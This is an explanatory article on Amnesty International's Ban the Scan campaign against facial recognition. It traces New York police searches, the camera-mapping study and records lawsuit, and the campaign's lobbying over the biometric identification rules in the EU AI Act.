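# Amnesty International's "Ban the Scan" campaign and the fight over facial recognition in the EU AI Act

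## The campaign's start in New York and what it demands

Ban the Scan is Amnesty International's campaign to ban facial recognition used to identify people, meaning software that compares a face in an image with stored faces to find out who someone is. The demand does not cover unlocking a phone with one's own face. Amnesty launched the campaign in New York City on 26 January 2021 and later extended its research to Hyderabad and the occupied Palestinian territories. From April 2021 it pressed the demand on the European Union, which was beginning work on the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence.

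The fullest version of the demand is a ban on the development, production, sale, use and export of facial recognition for identification, by both state agencies and private companies. It appears in Amnesty International's *EU*, a statement on the political deal that EU negotiators reached over the Act in December 2023. Other versions differ in ways that matter when comparing the demand with a statute. At the launch, Amnesty International (2021) asked for a ban on exports and a total ban on facial recognition "for mass surveillance purposes by the police and other government agencies", but did not include private users. Three months later, Amnesty International's *EUROPE* (2021), a response to the first draft of the AI Act, opposed identification "by state and private actors". A February 2022 release, Amnesty International's *New York City, USA*, still covered the private sector but again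 limited the demand to mass surveillance. By 2024, in advice on a draft convention on AI, Amnesty International (2024) was asking for a ban on "remote biometric surveillance technologies" that lead to mass and discriminatory surveillance, a category that includes more than facial recognition.

Amnesty International's *Inside the NYPD's Surveillance Machine* treats facial recognition for identification as mass surveillance, partly because developers can build such systems from millions of pictures scraped without consent. At the campaign's launch, Mutale Nkonde, who founded its partner AI for the People, added that police searches put innocent people in a "perpetual line up". On this view, a ban on identification and a ban on mass surveillance are equivalent. But many people would hesitate to call it mass surveillance when a detective runs one photograph of a shoplifter through a gallery of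 arrest photos. Anyone who rejects Amnesty's position will read the January 2021 demand as still allowing a good deal of ordinary detective work.

### How an identification works

A search starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown face, perhaps from a shop's security camera. Software finds the face and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that encodes its features. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists. The software compares this template with those in a database of known people and scores how similar they are. The operator then receives either every stored face that scores above a set threshold or the few that score highest. These are only possible matches, and a person has to decide whether one of them is the right face.

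The New York Police Department (NYPD) has used facial recognition since 2011. NYPD's *Facial Recognition Technology*, which took effect in March 2020 and was in force when the campaign began, describes what staff do in each search. An investigator uploads the image under a case number. A specialist in the Facial Identification Section checks that the purpose is permitted, chooses the probe image and runs it against a gallery of arrest and parole photographs. The specialist then compares the candidates by eye, checks their background and sends any likely one to a colleague for review, and a supervisor then approves or rejects it. The investigator receives a "possible match", with a notice that it does not by itself justify an arrest. Officers needed approval from the Chief of Detectives or the deputy commissioner for intelligence to search pictures outside the gallery. The current policy,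 NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), keeps these steps and adds the Chief of Department to the approving officials.

All this is retrospective identification, in which police search with images that a camera has already recorded. In live identification, software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist and alerts an officer within moments. The AI Act's terms for the two are "post" and "real-time" remote biometric identification, and much of the European argument was about the distinction between them. The NYPD states that it does no real-time facial recognition and that its cameras cannot do it, so by its own account the searches that prompted the campaign were all retrospective.

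Amnesty has always treated retrospective facial recognition as at least as serious as the live kind. Rasha Abdul Rahim, director of its technology programme, objected in April 2021 that the draft Act would still let police run "non-live" software over CCTV footage to track people's movements. In *EU*, a later appeal to the Act's negotiators, Amnesty and its coalition partners asked for a full ban on both kinds in publicly accessible spaces. This makes sense because a live system finds only people on a watchlist as they pass, whereas an archive of recordings lets an investigator pick a person afterwards and trace their earlier movements.

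Errors can occur at almost every step of a facial recognition search, starting with the picture. In April 2017 a store camera in New York filmed a man reportedly stealing beer. His face was partly obscured and the image was badly pixelated, and the police search produced no useful match. Detectives then searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, whom they thought the suspect resembled. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), a Georgetown University report listed on the AI Incident Database, describes the case.

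Larger searches also produce more false matches. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. Comparing one photo with a gallery of a million faces will then produce about one false match on average, even if the person in the photo is not in the gallery. A live system that checks 50,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 1,000 makes 50 million comparisons, so at the same rate it would raise about 50 false alarms. A higher match threshold reduces that number, but the system then misses more of the people it should find.

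False matches also affect some groups more than others. At the launch, Jumaane Williams, New York City's elected public advocate, cited a federal study that had found 10 to 100 times more false matches among Black women than among white men. The NYPD accepts that some studies have found such differences, but says that federal testers have since recorded major improvements and that several people review each candidate. It also says it knows of no case in the city where a facial recognition match led to a false arrest. Human review is a weaker safeguard than it may appear, because the software selects candidates for their likeness to the probe image, so reviewers see the faces most likely to mislead them.

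The review may also not be final. In August 2025 the Legal Aid Society (2025), which provides free legal defence in the city, wrote that when the Facial Identification Section finds no match, a unit of the Intelligence Division runs its own search and finds a possible match. It asked the city's Inspector General to find out whether anyone had approved those searches and which image databases the unit had used.

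### The launch and its two cases

Amnesty's New York partners included AI for the People, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), the Immigrant Defense Project, the New York Civil Liberties Union, the public advocate's office and State Senator Brad Hoylman. The Legal Aid Society and the Electronic Frontier Foundation joined them at the press conference. Their demands of legislators were more specific than the global demand. According to Amnesty International's *Civil Rights Groups, Lawmakers Call On NYC And NY State* (2021), they asked the state to pass Hoylman's bill S79, which would have barred law enforcement from using biometric surveillance, and asked the city to ban all its agencies from using facial recognition, though no city bill to do so existed yet.

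In the meantime, the campaign's website generated comments on police surveillance tools for residents to submit. A recent city law, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, required the police to review public comments on these tools until 25 February 2021. Amnesty planned to add a second tool later in the campaign to help residents file freedom of information requests about facial recognition in their own neighbourhoods.

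Amnesty's argument relied mainly on two local cases. In one, dozens of officers came to the apartment of Derrick Ingram, a co-founder of the protest group Warriors in the Garden, on 7 August 2020 and tried to force their way in. They accused him of assaulting an officer by shouting into a megaphone at a Black Lives Matter protest in June. They brought at least one helicopter and drones, and left only after Ingram had livestreamed the standoff and a crowd had gathered. One officer outside was caught on camera holding a "Facial Identification Section Informational Lead Report" that showed Ingram's face matched to an Instagram photo. The NYPD at first confirmed that it had used facial recognition, but by the campaign's launch it had not adequately disclosed the records in his case, according to Amnesty. The NYPD's 2020 procedure let investigators submit a social media picture as the probe, the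 image to be identified, but they needed a senior official's approval to search for a match among social media pictures. Amnesty's description of the report does not make clear which way the Instagram photo was used.

The other case involved a private landlord. In 2018 Nelson Management Group planned to install facial recognition cameras at Atlantic Plaza Towers, its housing complex in a mainly Black and Brown part of Brooklyn. Tenants led by Tranae Moran and Fabian Rogers organized against the plan, and the landlord responded by showing organizers stills of their own faces from the surveillance cameras and telling them to stop. The tenants took legal action and attracted press attention, and in November 2019 the company dropped the plan. The case is an odd choice for the release, which demanded a ban only on use by police and other government agencies. That ban would not have applied to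 the landlord, though one using the April wording would have.

The campaign has cited a figure of 22,000 police searches from the start, but sources disagree about the period it covers. The Next Web's *Amnesty International calls for ban on facial recognition* (2021) gives the period as "since 2017", while Amnesty gives 2016 to 2019 and says half of the searches were in 2019. The number comes from a police court filing. S.T.O.P. (2020), which obtained it through its own lawsuit, reports 22,069 searches between 8 October 2016 and 8 October 2019. Amnesty's years are therefore right, but its "half" is doubtful. The Facial Identification Section received 9,850 requests in all of 2019, which is less than half of 22,069 even though it includes twelve weeks after the search period ended. Amnesty's claim could be true only if officers often ran several searches per request.

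According to the same police statistics, the section handled 7,024 requests in 2018 and returned possible matches in 1,851, about a quarter. By the time Biometric Update reported the numbers, 998 of these had led to arrests, though we can't tell from that count how many of those arrested were the right people. The share of requests with possible matches was much the same in 2019, when the 2,510 matches included 68 in murder cases and 66 in rape cases. James O'Neill, then police commissioner, argued that careful use of the software makes mistaken identification by witnesses less likely, and such mistakes figure in 71 percent of the wrongful convictions documented by the Innocence Project. This is a serious argument against a total ban, which would give up any such benefit.

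### Counting the cameras

In spring 2021 Amnesty asked volunteers to find New York's surveillance cameras, and more than 7,000 people took part. According to Amnesty International's *Decode Surveillance NYC Methodology* (2022), each volunteer turned and zoomed a Google Street View panorama of an intersection, tagged every camera and recorded whether it was attached to a building, to a streetlight, traffic signal or pole, or to something else. For cameras on street poles, they also recorded the type. Amnesty assumed that pole cameras were public and building cameras were private. Three volunteers labelled each of 43,406 intersections, and the analysts used the median of the three counts so that one careless volunteer could not distort the result.

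The total was 25,536 cameras. Of these, 22,133 were on buildings and 3,317 on street poles. 2,266 of the pole cameras were dome cameras, which the police or the transport department most likely own. The true number is almost certainly higher. After experienced volunteers recounted a sample of 104 intersections, the analysts estimated that the original count had included between 24 and 46 percent of the building cameras and between 23 and 100 percent of the public ones.

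Amnesty then compared the density of public cameras alone with race and with stop-and-frisk, the police practice of stopping, questioning and patting down people whom officers find suspicious. The analysts assumed that each camera had a range of 120 metres, calculated how much of each census tract the cameras covered, and divided by the number of residents. The link with stop-and-frisk is the firmer finding. In 2019 the police made more stops per resident in areas with more public cameras per resident, and the relation was roughly linear. But both figures are divided by the number of residents, so a busy commercial district where few people live will score high on each. The reason for the correlation is also unclear, since police may put cameras where they already make stops, or concentrate both where they record more crime.

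The evidence for a racial pattern is weaker than Amnesty's publicity suggested. Amnesty announced that in the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, the higher the proportion of non-white residents, the higher the concentration of cameras. The analysis measured the "non-white" proportion as Black and Hispanic residents' share of all Black, Hispanic and white residents, which leaves out Asian New Yorkers. The link is statistically significant at the 5 percent level in Brooklyn and Queens, but narrowly misses significance in the Bronx (p = 0.053). When the model includes income, the link remains significant only in Queens. The analysts' notes describe it as "a small signal". Manhattan has a strong link in the opposite direction, with fewer cameras per resident where more Black and Hispanic people live. The methodology reasonably treats Manhattan as a special case because so many people there are commuters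 and visitors, but the press release did not mention the result.

A larger limit is that the study counted cameras that could supply a picture for facial recognition, whether or not they ever did. Amnesty called them "facial recognition compatible", but even that rests on an assumption, since nobody outside the police knew the cameras' specifications. Citizen Evidence Lab (2021), Amnesty's site for investigative methods, describes how a designer modelled a commercial camera of about the same age. It could capture a usable face at 200 metres with a 4K sensor and undemanding software, but only at 60 metres with a lower-resolution sensor and stricter software. Amnesty's finding that a protester walking from the subway to Washington Square Park was under police cameras for the whole route therefore shows exposure to cameras, not use of facial recognition. The NYPD maintains that it analyses footage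 only when it is relevant to a crime and does not use facial recognition to identify people in crowds or at rallies. The map cannot confirm or refute this, so Amnesty had to go to the department's records for evidence of actual use.

### The lawsuit over police records

Amnesty had asked for those records before the campaign began, in a freedom of information request filed on 15 September 2020 about surveillance of that summer's Black Lives Matter protests. The police refused the request on 29 January 2021, three days after the launch, and rejected an appeal in March. In July, S.T.O.P. and the law firm Quinn Emanuel sued on Amnesty's behalf, according to S.T.O.P.'s case page, *Amnesty International USA -against- New York City Police Department*. The police argued that the request, which at first covered more than 30 million documents, was too burdensome. Negotiations between the lawyers reduced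 that number to 2,700, ID Tech reported.

Amnesty won in 2022. Justice Laurence Love of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, found that Amnesty had "utterly refuted" the claim of excessive burden. The police had to disclose each of the 2,700 documents or give a specific reason for withholding it, though Amnesty International's *USA* presented the ruling as an order to disclose them. Biometric Update noted in *NYPD to produce biometric monitoring of protesters or reply individually* that the court had set no deadline.

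Amnesty and S.T.O.P. did not publish their first findings, drawn from more than 2,700 documents, until November 2025. Amnesty International's *USA* (2025) lists them. On New Year's Eve 2019, police ran facial recognition on two men in Times Square after a report that they "were not dancing like everyone else" and that one had shouted into his phone in a Middle Eastern language. In April 2020, officers used it to identify two singers because of the content of their music video. In June, they used it to identify a Black Lives Matter protester who had written "cops should die" on social media. The records also show that the department stopped tracking the accuracy of its facial recognition in 2015, after finding the error rate too high.

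These are the two groups' interpretations of the files, and both groups want a ban. But the April and June cases came after the March 2020 procedure took effect, and that procedure permits a search for a suspect only where there is a basis to believe that the person has committed, is committing or is about to commit a crime. If the groups describe the music video case correctly, it is hard to see how it met that test. Unlike the camera map, the documents give the campaign records of searches that officers made. But a few cases among thousands of searches do not establish how common such uses were.

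### New York in late 2026

Ban the Scan in New York is now a coalition of 27 organizations, with Amnesty, S.T.O.P., the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Legal Aid Society on its steering committee. The coalition's site, Ban the Scan's *Your face is not a serial number*, lists four bills in the state legislature, which would ban facial recognition by law enforcement, landlords, businesses open to the public and schools. It lists two more in the City Council. (A counter on the same page puts the total at seven.)

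Intro 213, sponsored by Councilmember Shahana Hanif, has come furthest of the city bills. Hanif first introduced a version in 2023. It would bar arenas, shops and other businesses open to the public from identifying or verifying customers by face, voice, gait or other bodily features, and from selling or sharing such data. Customers could sue, with damages of up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless breach. The second bill, Intro 428, would ban facial recognition in residential buildings, the issue at Atlantic Plaza Towers. *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026) reports that both bills went to the council's technology committee in March 2026.

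Much of the momentum comes from Madison Square Garden, whose owner, James Dolan, has used facial recognition to keep out lawyers from firms that are suing his company. At a rally outside the arena in August, Hanif announced the support of Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration, and that week Intro 213 reached 28 sponsors in the 51-member council. The bill needs the backing of the speaker, Julie Menin, who had not endorsed it, according to *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026). Facilities Dive reported critics' complaint that the bill is too broad because it covers every "place of public accommodation", a very wide category in city law. Mamdani himself endorsed the bill in an interview with *Wired*, and S.T.O.P. welcomed his endorsement on 5 November.

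Majority sponsorship has not been enough before. In November 2025 Amnesty reported that two city measures had it, but a year later the coalition was still asking for its bans. Intro 213 also would not bind the police, whose searches were the campaign's first target in New York. One of the state bills covers police use of the technology, as a state bill did in 2021. When the council outlawed surveillance pricing (setting individual prices from customers' personal data) on 13 November 2026, S.T.O.P. again called for a ban on facial recognition in businesses. By then, neither the city nor the state had passed any of the coalition's bills.

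## How Amnesty and its partners lobbied the EU institutions

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft prohibited police from using live remote biometric identification, or RBI, in publicly accessible spaces (physical places the public can enter, whoever owns them), with exceptions. It classed other uses of RBI as "high-risk", which the Act permits subject to duties such as documentation and human oversight. Amnesty International responded as part of Ban the Scan, complaining that the draft left gaps for private users of live facial recognition and that police could use it on people suspected of entering or living in a member state irregularly. The second complaint seems to misread the draft. The Commission had taken its list of crimes from the European Arrest Warrant, which includes helping others to enter or stay illegally but not illegal entry itself.

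Ban the Scan does not appear to have had a formal European phase. In June 2021 Access Now, a digital rights group, listed it as New York's campaign and Reclaim Your Face as Europe's. Amnesty's European Institutions Office still brought the campaign's demand for a ban to lawmakers in Brussels, citing research the campaign had done elsewhere.

The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments agree a common position, could amend the Commission's draft. Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache led Parliament's work as co-rapporteurs. The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and Parliament followed in June 2023. The two then negotiated the final text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. Amnesty therefore mostly tried to win over members of Parliament until June 2023, and afterwards tried to stop them from giving way to the governments.

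### The coalitions

Amnesty did much of this work with other groups, sometimes helping to draft texts and sometimes only signing them. In June 2021, it helped draft an open call with Access Now, Human Rights Watch, European Digital Rights (EDRi) and two digital and consumer rights groups from India and Brazil. More than 170 organizations signed, according to Amnesty International (2021). They asked lawmakers worldwide to ban uses of facial recognition and other remote biometric identification that enable mass surveillance or discriminatory targeted surveillance.

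Amnesty was a partner in the European campaign, Reclaim Your Face, but not an organizer. The campaign's main instrument was a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition that the Commission must answer if a million EU citizens sign it. The organizers collected signatures from 17 February 2021 to 1 August 2022 and got almost 80,000, about 8 percent of the target. Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) attributes this partly to the organizers' refusal to use targeted advertising on social media, which all six successful initiatives had used. That may well be true, but support was also uneven. Almost 30,000 of the signatures came from Germany, and about 50,000 came from the other 26 member states combined.

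The campaign did better with politicians. In ARTICLE 19's *Open letter to MEPs* (2022), dated 10 May, 53 organizations asked members of Parliament to extend the draft's ban to private users and retrospective identification, and to delete its exceptions. Amnesty did not sign the letter. That month, groups from four countries met both co-rapporteurs, and Tudorache then promised to table amendments for a more comprehensive ban.

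Reclaim Your Face counted this as a result of its work, but also wrote that he had heard the views of colleagues in a majority of Parliament's political groups. Parliament already leaned towards the campaigners' position. The previous October, it had passed a non-binding resolution calling for a ban on biometric mass surveillance by police.

EDRi also led a coalition on the AI Act as a whole, which it began to coordinate in 2020, before the Commission published a draft. Amnesty's role in the coalition grew. Amnesty was not among the nine drafters of the coalition's first big statement on the draft, EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021), though its Brussels office posted the text on its own site. By July 2023, as the trilogues began, Amnesty was one of 13 drafters of a new statement, Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues* (2023), which lists 150 names.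 In it, the coalition demanded a full ban on live and retrospective RBI in publicly accessible spaces "by all actors, without exception".

Protect Not Surveil, a coalition on technology and migration, grew out of a working group within the EDRi coalition. Amnesty was a member but not part of the core group. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*, Caterina Rodelli of Access Now said the members organized partly because some people in the digital rights field did not see migration as a priority in the Act. In December 2022, Amnesty joined 163 other organizations and 29 individuals in a letter asking the EU institutions to protect migrants as well as citizens. Amnesty did not draft the letter, which European Civic Forum's *Joint Statement* (2022) credits to Access Now, EDRi and two migration groups.

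### The letters of 2023

Amnesty's most senior appeal also focused on migration. On 26 April 2023, about two weeks before Parliament's lead committees planned to vote, its secretary general, Agnès Callamard, wrote to Tudorache and Benifei and copied in the committees' members. In Amnesty International's *Open letter to the rapporteurs on the EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2023), she asked for four prohibitions and listed remote biometric identification (RBI) last, after automated risk profiling of migrants, forecasting tools that help states block migration, and "deception detectors" and other purported emotion-recognition software.

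Callamard welcomed Parliament's commitment to outlaw RBI in publicly accessible spaces and asked it to extend the ban to both live and retrospective identification, to EU borders, to areas in and around detention facilities, and to exports. The public cannot freely enter a detention centre or a border control area, so a ban limited to publicly accessible spaces could leave out the places where migrants most often meet the police. When Amnesty International announced the letter, Mher Hakobyan, its adviser on AI regulation, said that companies should not export systems that the EU prohibits and that high-risk systems for export should meet the same rules as those for sale in the EU.

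In September, during the trilogues, Amnesty International called on EU lawmakers for a full ban and cited a coalition of more than 155 organizations. This was probably the group that had signed the July statement, plus a few late signatories. Amnesty's summary of the joint demand also mentioned border areas and the surroundings of detention facilities, which the July statement had not named in its proposed ban on remote biometric identification (RBI).

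Amnesty also lobbied at least one government directly. On 28 September, Amnesty and AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decisions, wrote to Germany's justice minister, Marco Buschmann, and economy minister, Robert Habeck, whose ministries led the country's negotiations on the Act. In AlgorithmWatch's *Gewährleisten Sie den Schutz der Menschen und Menschenrechte* (2023), they asked the ministers to exclude both live and retrospective identification from publicly accessible spaces and to oppose a blanket exemption for national security. In their 2021 coalition agreement, the governing parties had committed to ruling out biometric recognition in public. Germany's position mattered because most of the pressure for exceptions came from the Council, where Germany has one of the largest votes.

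In October, before a trilogue on the 24th, Amnesty and 11 other groups wrote to the co-rapporteurs, asking them to hold on to what Parliament had already adopted. They warned in Access Now's *European Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* that giving up Parliament's protections would make the Act "unacceptable and unfit for purpose". Parliament's position still allowed police some retrospective identification with a judge's approval, so the groups were defending less than the full ban they had demanded in July. This was reasonable, since the alternative was the Council's text.

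In November Hakobyan criticized lawmakers for their reluctance to ban exports. On 8 December, while the final negotiation was still running, Amnesty signed a last joint letter with 69 other organizations and 34 individuals. EDRi's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023) accused governments of pushing to allow mass biometric surveillance in public, exempt national security altogether and permit the export of banned systems. It also referred to "extremist demands for police to be able to discriminate". The governments had sought permission to use certain tools, and the signatories inferred the discrimination from how they expected those tools to work. The negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December.

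None of these letters mentions a meeting between Amnesty and the negotiators, and official records are a poor guide to whether any took place. According to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear*, members of Parliament often log meetings under names that differ from those in the EU's Transparency Register of lobbyists, so nobody can match the two lists reliably. Members also logged meetings far less often while they were working on the Act. They recorded 64,151 in the whole term that ended in 2024, and almost as many in less than two years of the next, after a reform of the rules.

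### Why the groups rejected safeguards

Amnesty and its partners asked for a ban rather than tighter conditions on police because they believed that no technical or legal safeguard could remove the threat. They explained their reasoning most fully in the June 2021 *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies* (Statewatch, 2021).

The groups argued that developers and authorities usually obtain the faces in their databases without people's knowledge or free consent. They also argued that when cameras can identify anyone instantly, people become more reluctant to protest or speak freely, even if they only suspect that the software is running. In their view, legal controls do little about this "chilling effect", since a passer-by cannot know whether a judge has approved a search that day. Once the equipment is in place, authorities also have an incentive to find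 new uses for it, and the groups thought no oversight could prevent this "function creep".

By the same reasoning, the groups wanted to bar government agencies from using the results of searches run by companies, such as a shop or a stadium, so that police could not get around a ban. They also rejected a moratorium, a temporary halt while researchers gather evidence, because they believed more evidence would only confirm the case for a permanent ban.

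More diverse training data might reduce facial recognition systems' errors on darker skin, but the groups argued that this would only "perfect them as instruments of surveillance". Amnesty often cites error rates, including in its reply to the Commission, but its position does not depend on them, because it would oppose even a perfectly accurate system.

The 53 organizations that wrote to Parliament in 2022 also made the argument in legal terms. They claimed that RBI in public undermines the essence of the rights to privacy and data protection. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows governments to limit most rights where this is necessary and proportionate, but never to destroy the essence of a right. If the claim is correct, no purpose can justify RBI in public, so the law cannot allow exceptions. Otherwise, the test is whether each use is proportionate, which depends heavily on what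 the police are looking for and who supervises them.

### The case for exceptions

The Commission's draft allowed live identification for three purposes: to search for specific victims of crime, including missing children; to prevent a terrorist attack or another specific and imminent threat to life; and to find suspects in serious crimes. Police would need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority, except in urgent cases, when they could seek it afterwards. The Commission reasoned that the public interest outweighed the risks in these narrow situations. In Parliament, the centre-right European People's Party also wanted exceptions for missing children and terrorism.

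Suppose someone has abducted a child and the police believe the two will pass through a certain railway station today. Software could compare every face there with the child's photograph, which officers watching dozens of screens could not do reliably. A total ban forbids this, even if a judge approves it and the police delete all the other data within seconds.

The campaigners' best answer is that the exception limits only whom the police look for. To find one abducted child, the software has to process the face of everyone who walks past. The cameras and software must also be in place before the abduction, so a rule for rare emergencies can lead to permanent equipment in many stations. The 53 organizations added that writing the exceptions into law would itself do harm, because it could give a legal basis to practices that existing data protection rules should already forbid.

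These are good reasons to doubt that the exceptions are as narrow as they look, but they do not show that scanning one station for one day is worse than failing to find the child. The June 2021 call asserted that any benefits "will always be vastly outweighed" and that police already have sufficient resources without the technology, but it gave no measurements of the benefits or the harms. Such measurements are also missing for retrospective searches, where the New York police had argued that the software can correct mistaken witnesses.

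The campaigners had support from the EU's main privacy regulators. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor jointly recommended a general ban on RBI in publicly accessible spaces. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, was less categorical. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, decided in July 2023, it ruled against Russia over the use of facial recognition to identify and arrest a peaceful protester who had travelled on the Moscow metro. The judges agreed that such use could have a chilling effect. But they also wrote that detailed rules and strong safeguards are essential when police use the technology, which suggests they thought safeguards could be enough in some cases.

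### Research abroad and the export ban

Amnesty drew on its research in New York, Hyderabad and the occupied Palestinian territories to show what the technology does in practice. In Hyderabad, Amnesty and its partners mapped outdoor cameras in two neighbourhoods in 2021 and estimated that the cameras covered more than half of the area. Like the New York map, the Hyderabad map shows only exposure to cameras.

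*Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes Red Wolf, a facial recognition system at Israeli checkpoints in Hebron. It scans Palestinians' faces without their consent and compares them with a database. Soldiers can refuse passage to people the system does not recognize, including those trying to get home. Amnesty told EU lawmakers that Israeli authorities were using facial recognition to restrict Palestinians' movement and their access to basic rights.

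The abuses in Hyderabad and Hebron cannot show that the judicial control the Commission was proposing would fail in Europe, because the police and soldiers there did not work under that kind of control. New York is a closer test because its police had written limits, and records that Amnesty obtained suggest that officers sometimes ignored them. But the New York rules relied on police supervisors, not judges, and Amnesty published those findings almost two years after the deal in Brussels.

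The research abroad lends stronger support to the demand to ban exports. Amnesty argued that if the EU finds a technology too dangerous to use on its own residents, it should not let European companies sell it to governments that will use it on other people. In Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*, Hakobyan called the failure to act on this a "flagrant double-standard". He also argued in September that international law requires EU states to ensure that companies in their jurisdiction do not profit from human rights abuses by exporting mass surveillance tools.

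His main example was TKH Security, a Dutch company whose cameras Israeli police use in occupied East Jerusalem. The example fits poorly in a campaign about the AI Act because Amnesty describes the products as cameras, and an ordinary camera is not an AI system. Unless TKH also supplied recognition software, a clause in the Act against exporting banned AI might not have stopped the sale.

Hakobyan's other example, sales to China by companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands, fits better because it includes at least one sale of the kind that an export ban in the Act could have covered. Amnesty reported in 2020 that the French company Morpho, now Idemia, had won a contract in 2015 to supply facial recognition equipment to the Shanghai police.

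Part of Amnesty's argument was that the EU should stop its own companies from profiting from abuse, and this holds even if the buyer can go elsewhere. A government might object that other suppliers would fill the gap, and Amnesty's own research gives some support to this objection, since it also found cameras from the Chinese company Hikvision in East Jerusalem.

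## What Parliament voted for and what the final AI Act allows

The AI Act's rule on live identification went through four official versions, which differ mainly in who they apply to and how many exceptions they contain. Parliament's version of June 2023 came closest to Amnesty's demand. The final Act of 2024 returned to the outline of the Commission's first draft, but with a shorter list of crimes and more checks on the police.

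### From the Commission's draft to Parliament's vote

In April 2021, the Commission proposed to ban only four practices, including live identification by police. *AI Act proposal* (Gross, 2021), a presentation to national officials, lists the others as subliminal manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scoring by public authorities. The draft made three exceptions to the ban on live identification, but police could use them only in countries that passed a law allowing it.

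The governments wanted broader exceptions to the ban. The Council's position, adopted by ministers on 6 December 2022, kept the ban in principle but would have let police and border guards use live identification in many cases, heise online's *AI Regulation* reported. It added threats to critical infrastructure to the grounds for such use. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, it also exempted AI systems for military, defence and national security use. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023) criticised the ministers for watering down the ban despite dissent from Germany and reportedly from Austria. Germany's dissent may help explain why Amnesty later wrote to German ministers.

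In Parliament, by contrast, 24 members of the two lead committees proposed in June 2022 to ban all remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, live or retrospective, by anyone. EDRi's *European Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban on biometric mass* (2022), by the Reclaim Your Face campaign, counted these 24 as representing 158 members, because several led on the Act for their political groups or had tabled amendments in their group's name. Benifei was one of the 24. Another 18 members wanted to ban live use by anyone, without exceptions, but not retrospective use. Tudorache held much the same view.

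The figure of 158 supporters is generous, and it is still less than a quarter of Parliament. The campaign counted opponents individually, so the two members who led on the Act for the European People's Party (EPP), Parliament's largest group, appear as only two of the 14 people who wanted a less restrictive ban. If the campaign had counted opponents the way it counted supporters, those two would have stood for their whole group.

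On 11 May 2023, the committees voted 84 to 7, with 12 abstentions, for a draft position that banned all live identification in publicly accessible spaces. The day before the plenary vote, Amnesty International warned that the full Parliament might undo what the committees had agreed. The warning was reasonable, since the EPP had tabled amendments to restore exceptions for the police. Parliament rejected them on 14 June and adopted the whole position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Because that vote covered the entire Act, it does not show that 499 members wanted a total ban on live identification.

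Parliament voted to ban police from using identification systems, except retrospectively to prosecute serious crimes after a judge had authorized it (Pingen, 2023, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*). Parliament's full position, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), also extended the Act to EU-based providers that supply prohibited systems outside the Union. It is unclear how far this would have stopped exports of live identification systems, because Parliament banned their use but not their sale.

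Amnesty International welcomed the vote the same day. Hakobyan said that "the only safeguard against RBI is an outright ban" and asked negotiators to outlaw the development, sale, use and export of facial recognition. He did not mention the exception for retrospective searches. He criticized Parliament on migration, where it had declined to ban discriminatory risk profiling and the forecasting systems that states use to stop people from crossing borders.

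The table compares the four texts with the fullest version of Amnesty's demand.

| | Amnesty's demand | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live use by police | Ban | Ban with three exceptions | Ban with wider exceptions | Ban without exceptions | Ban with three exceptions, if national law allows them |
| Live use by others | Ban | No ban; high-risk | No ban; high-risk | Ban | No ban; high-risk, and data protection law applies |
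| Retrospective use | Ban | No ban; high-risk | No ban; high-risk | Ban, except for serious crimes with a judge's approval | No ban; high-risk, with extra conditions for police |
| Borders | Ban, including border and detention areas | No specific ban | Live use by border guards in many cases | No specific ban | Border control outside the live ban |
| Development and sale | Ban | No ban | No ban | No general ban | No ban |
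| Export | Ban | No ban | No ban | Act extends to EU providers of prohibited systems | No ban |

All four texts are broader than the campaign's demand in one respect, because they cover remote biometric identification, which includes recognition by gait, voice and other bodily features as well as by face.

### The final ban on live identification

Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council approved it on 21 May, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 12 July, according to European Sources Online. The ban on live identification took effect in February 2025.

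The ban is in Article 5(1)(h) of the adopted text, which the Council of the EU published. Police may not use live identification in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is either present or foreseeable;
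- to locate or identify a suspect in a crime listed in the Act's Annex II, if that crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

The word "foreseeable" can be read broadly. A capital city under a long-running terror alert might meet that test for months, although each use would still need its own limits in time and place. The Council's point about critical infrastructure remains only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, where damage to infrastructure counts if it would put people's lives or safety in imminent danger.

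Annex II of the AI Act has 16 entries, including terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, drug trafficking, armed robbery and environmental crime. The European Commission's list had all 32 types of crime from the European Arrest Warrant rules and a three-year sentence threshold. Annex II does not include theft or fraud, and it drops the Commission's entry for helping people enter a country illegally.

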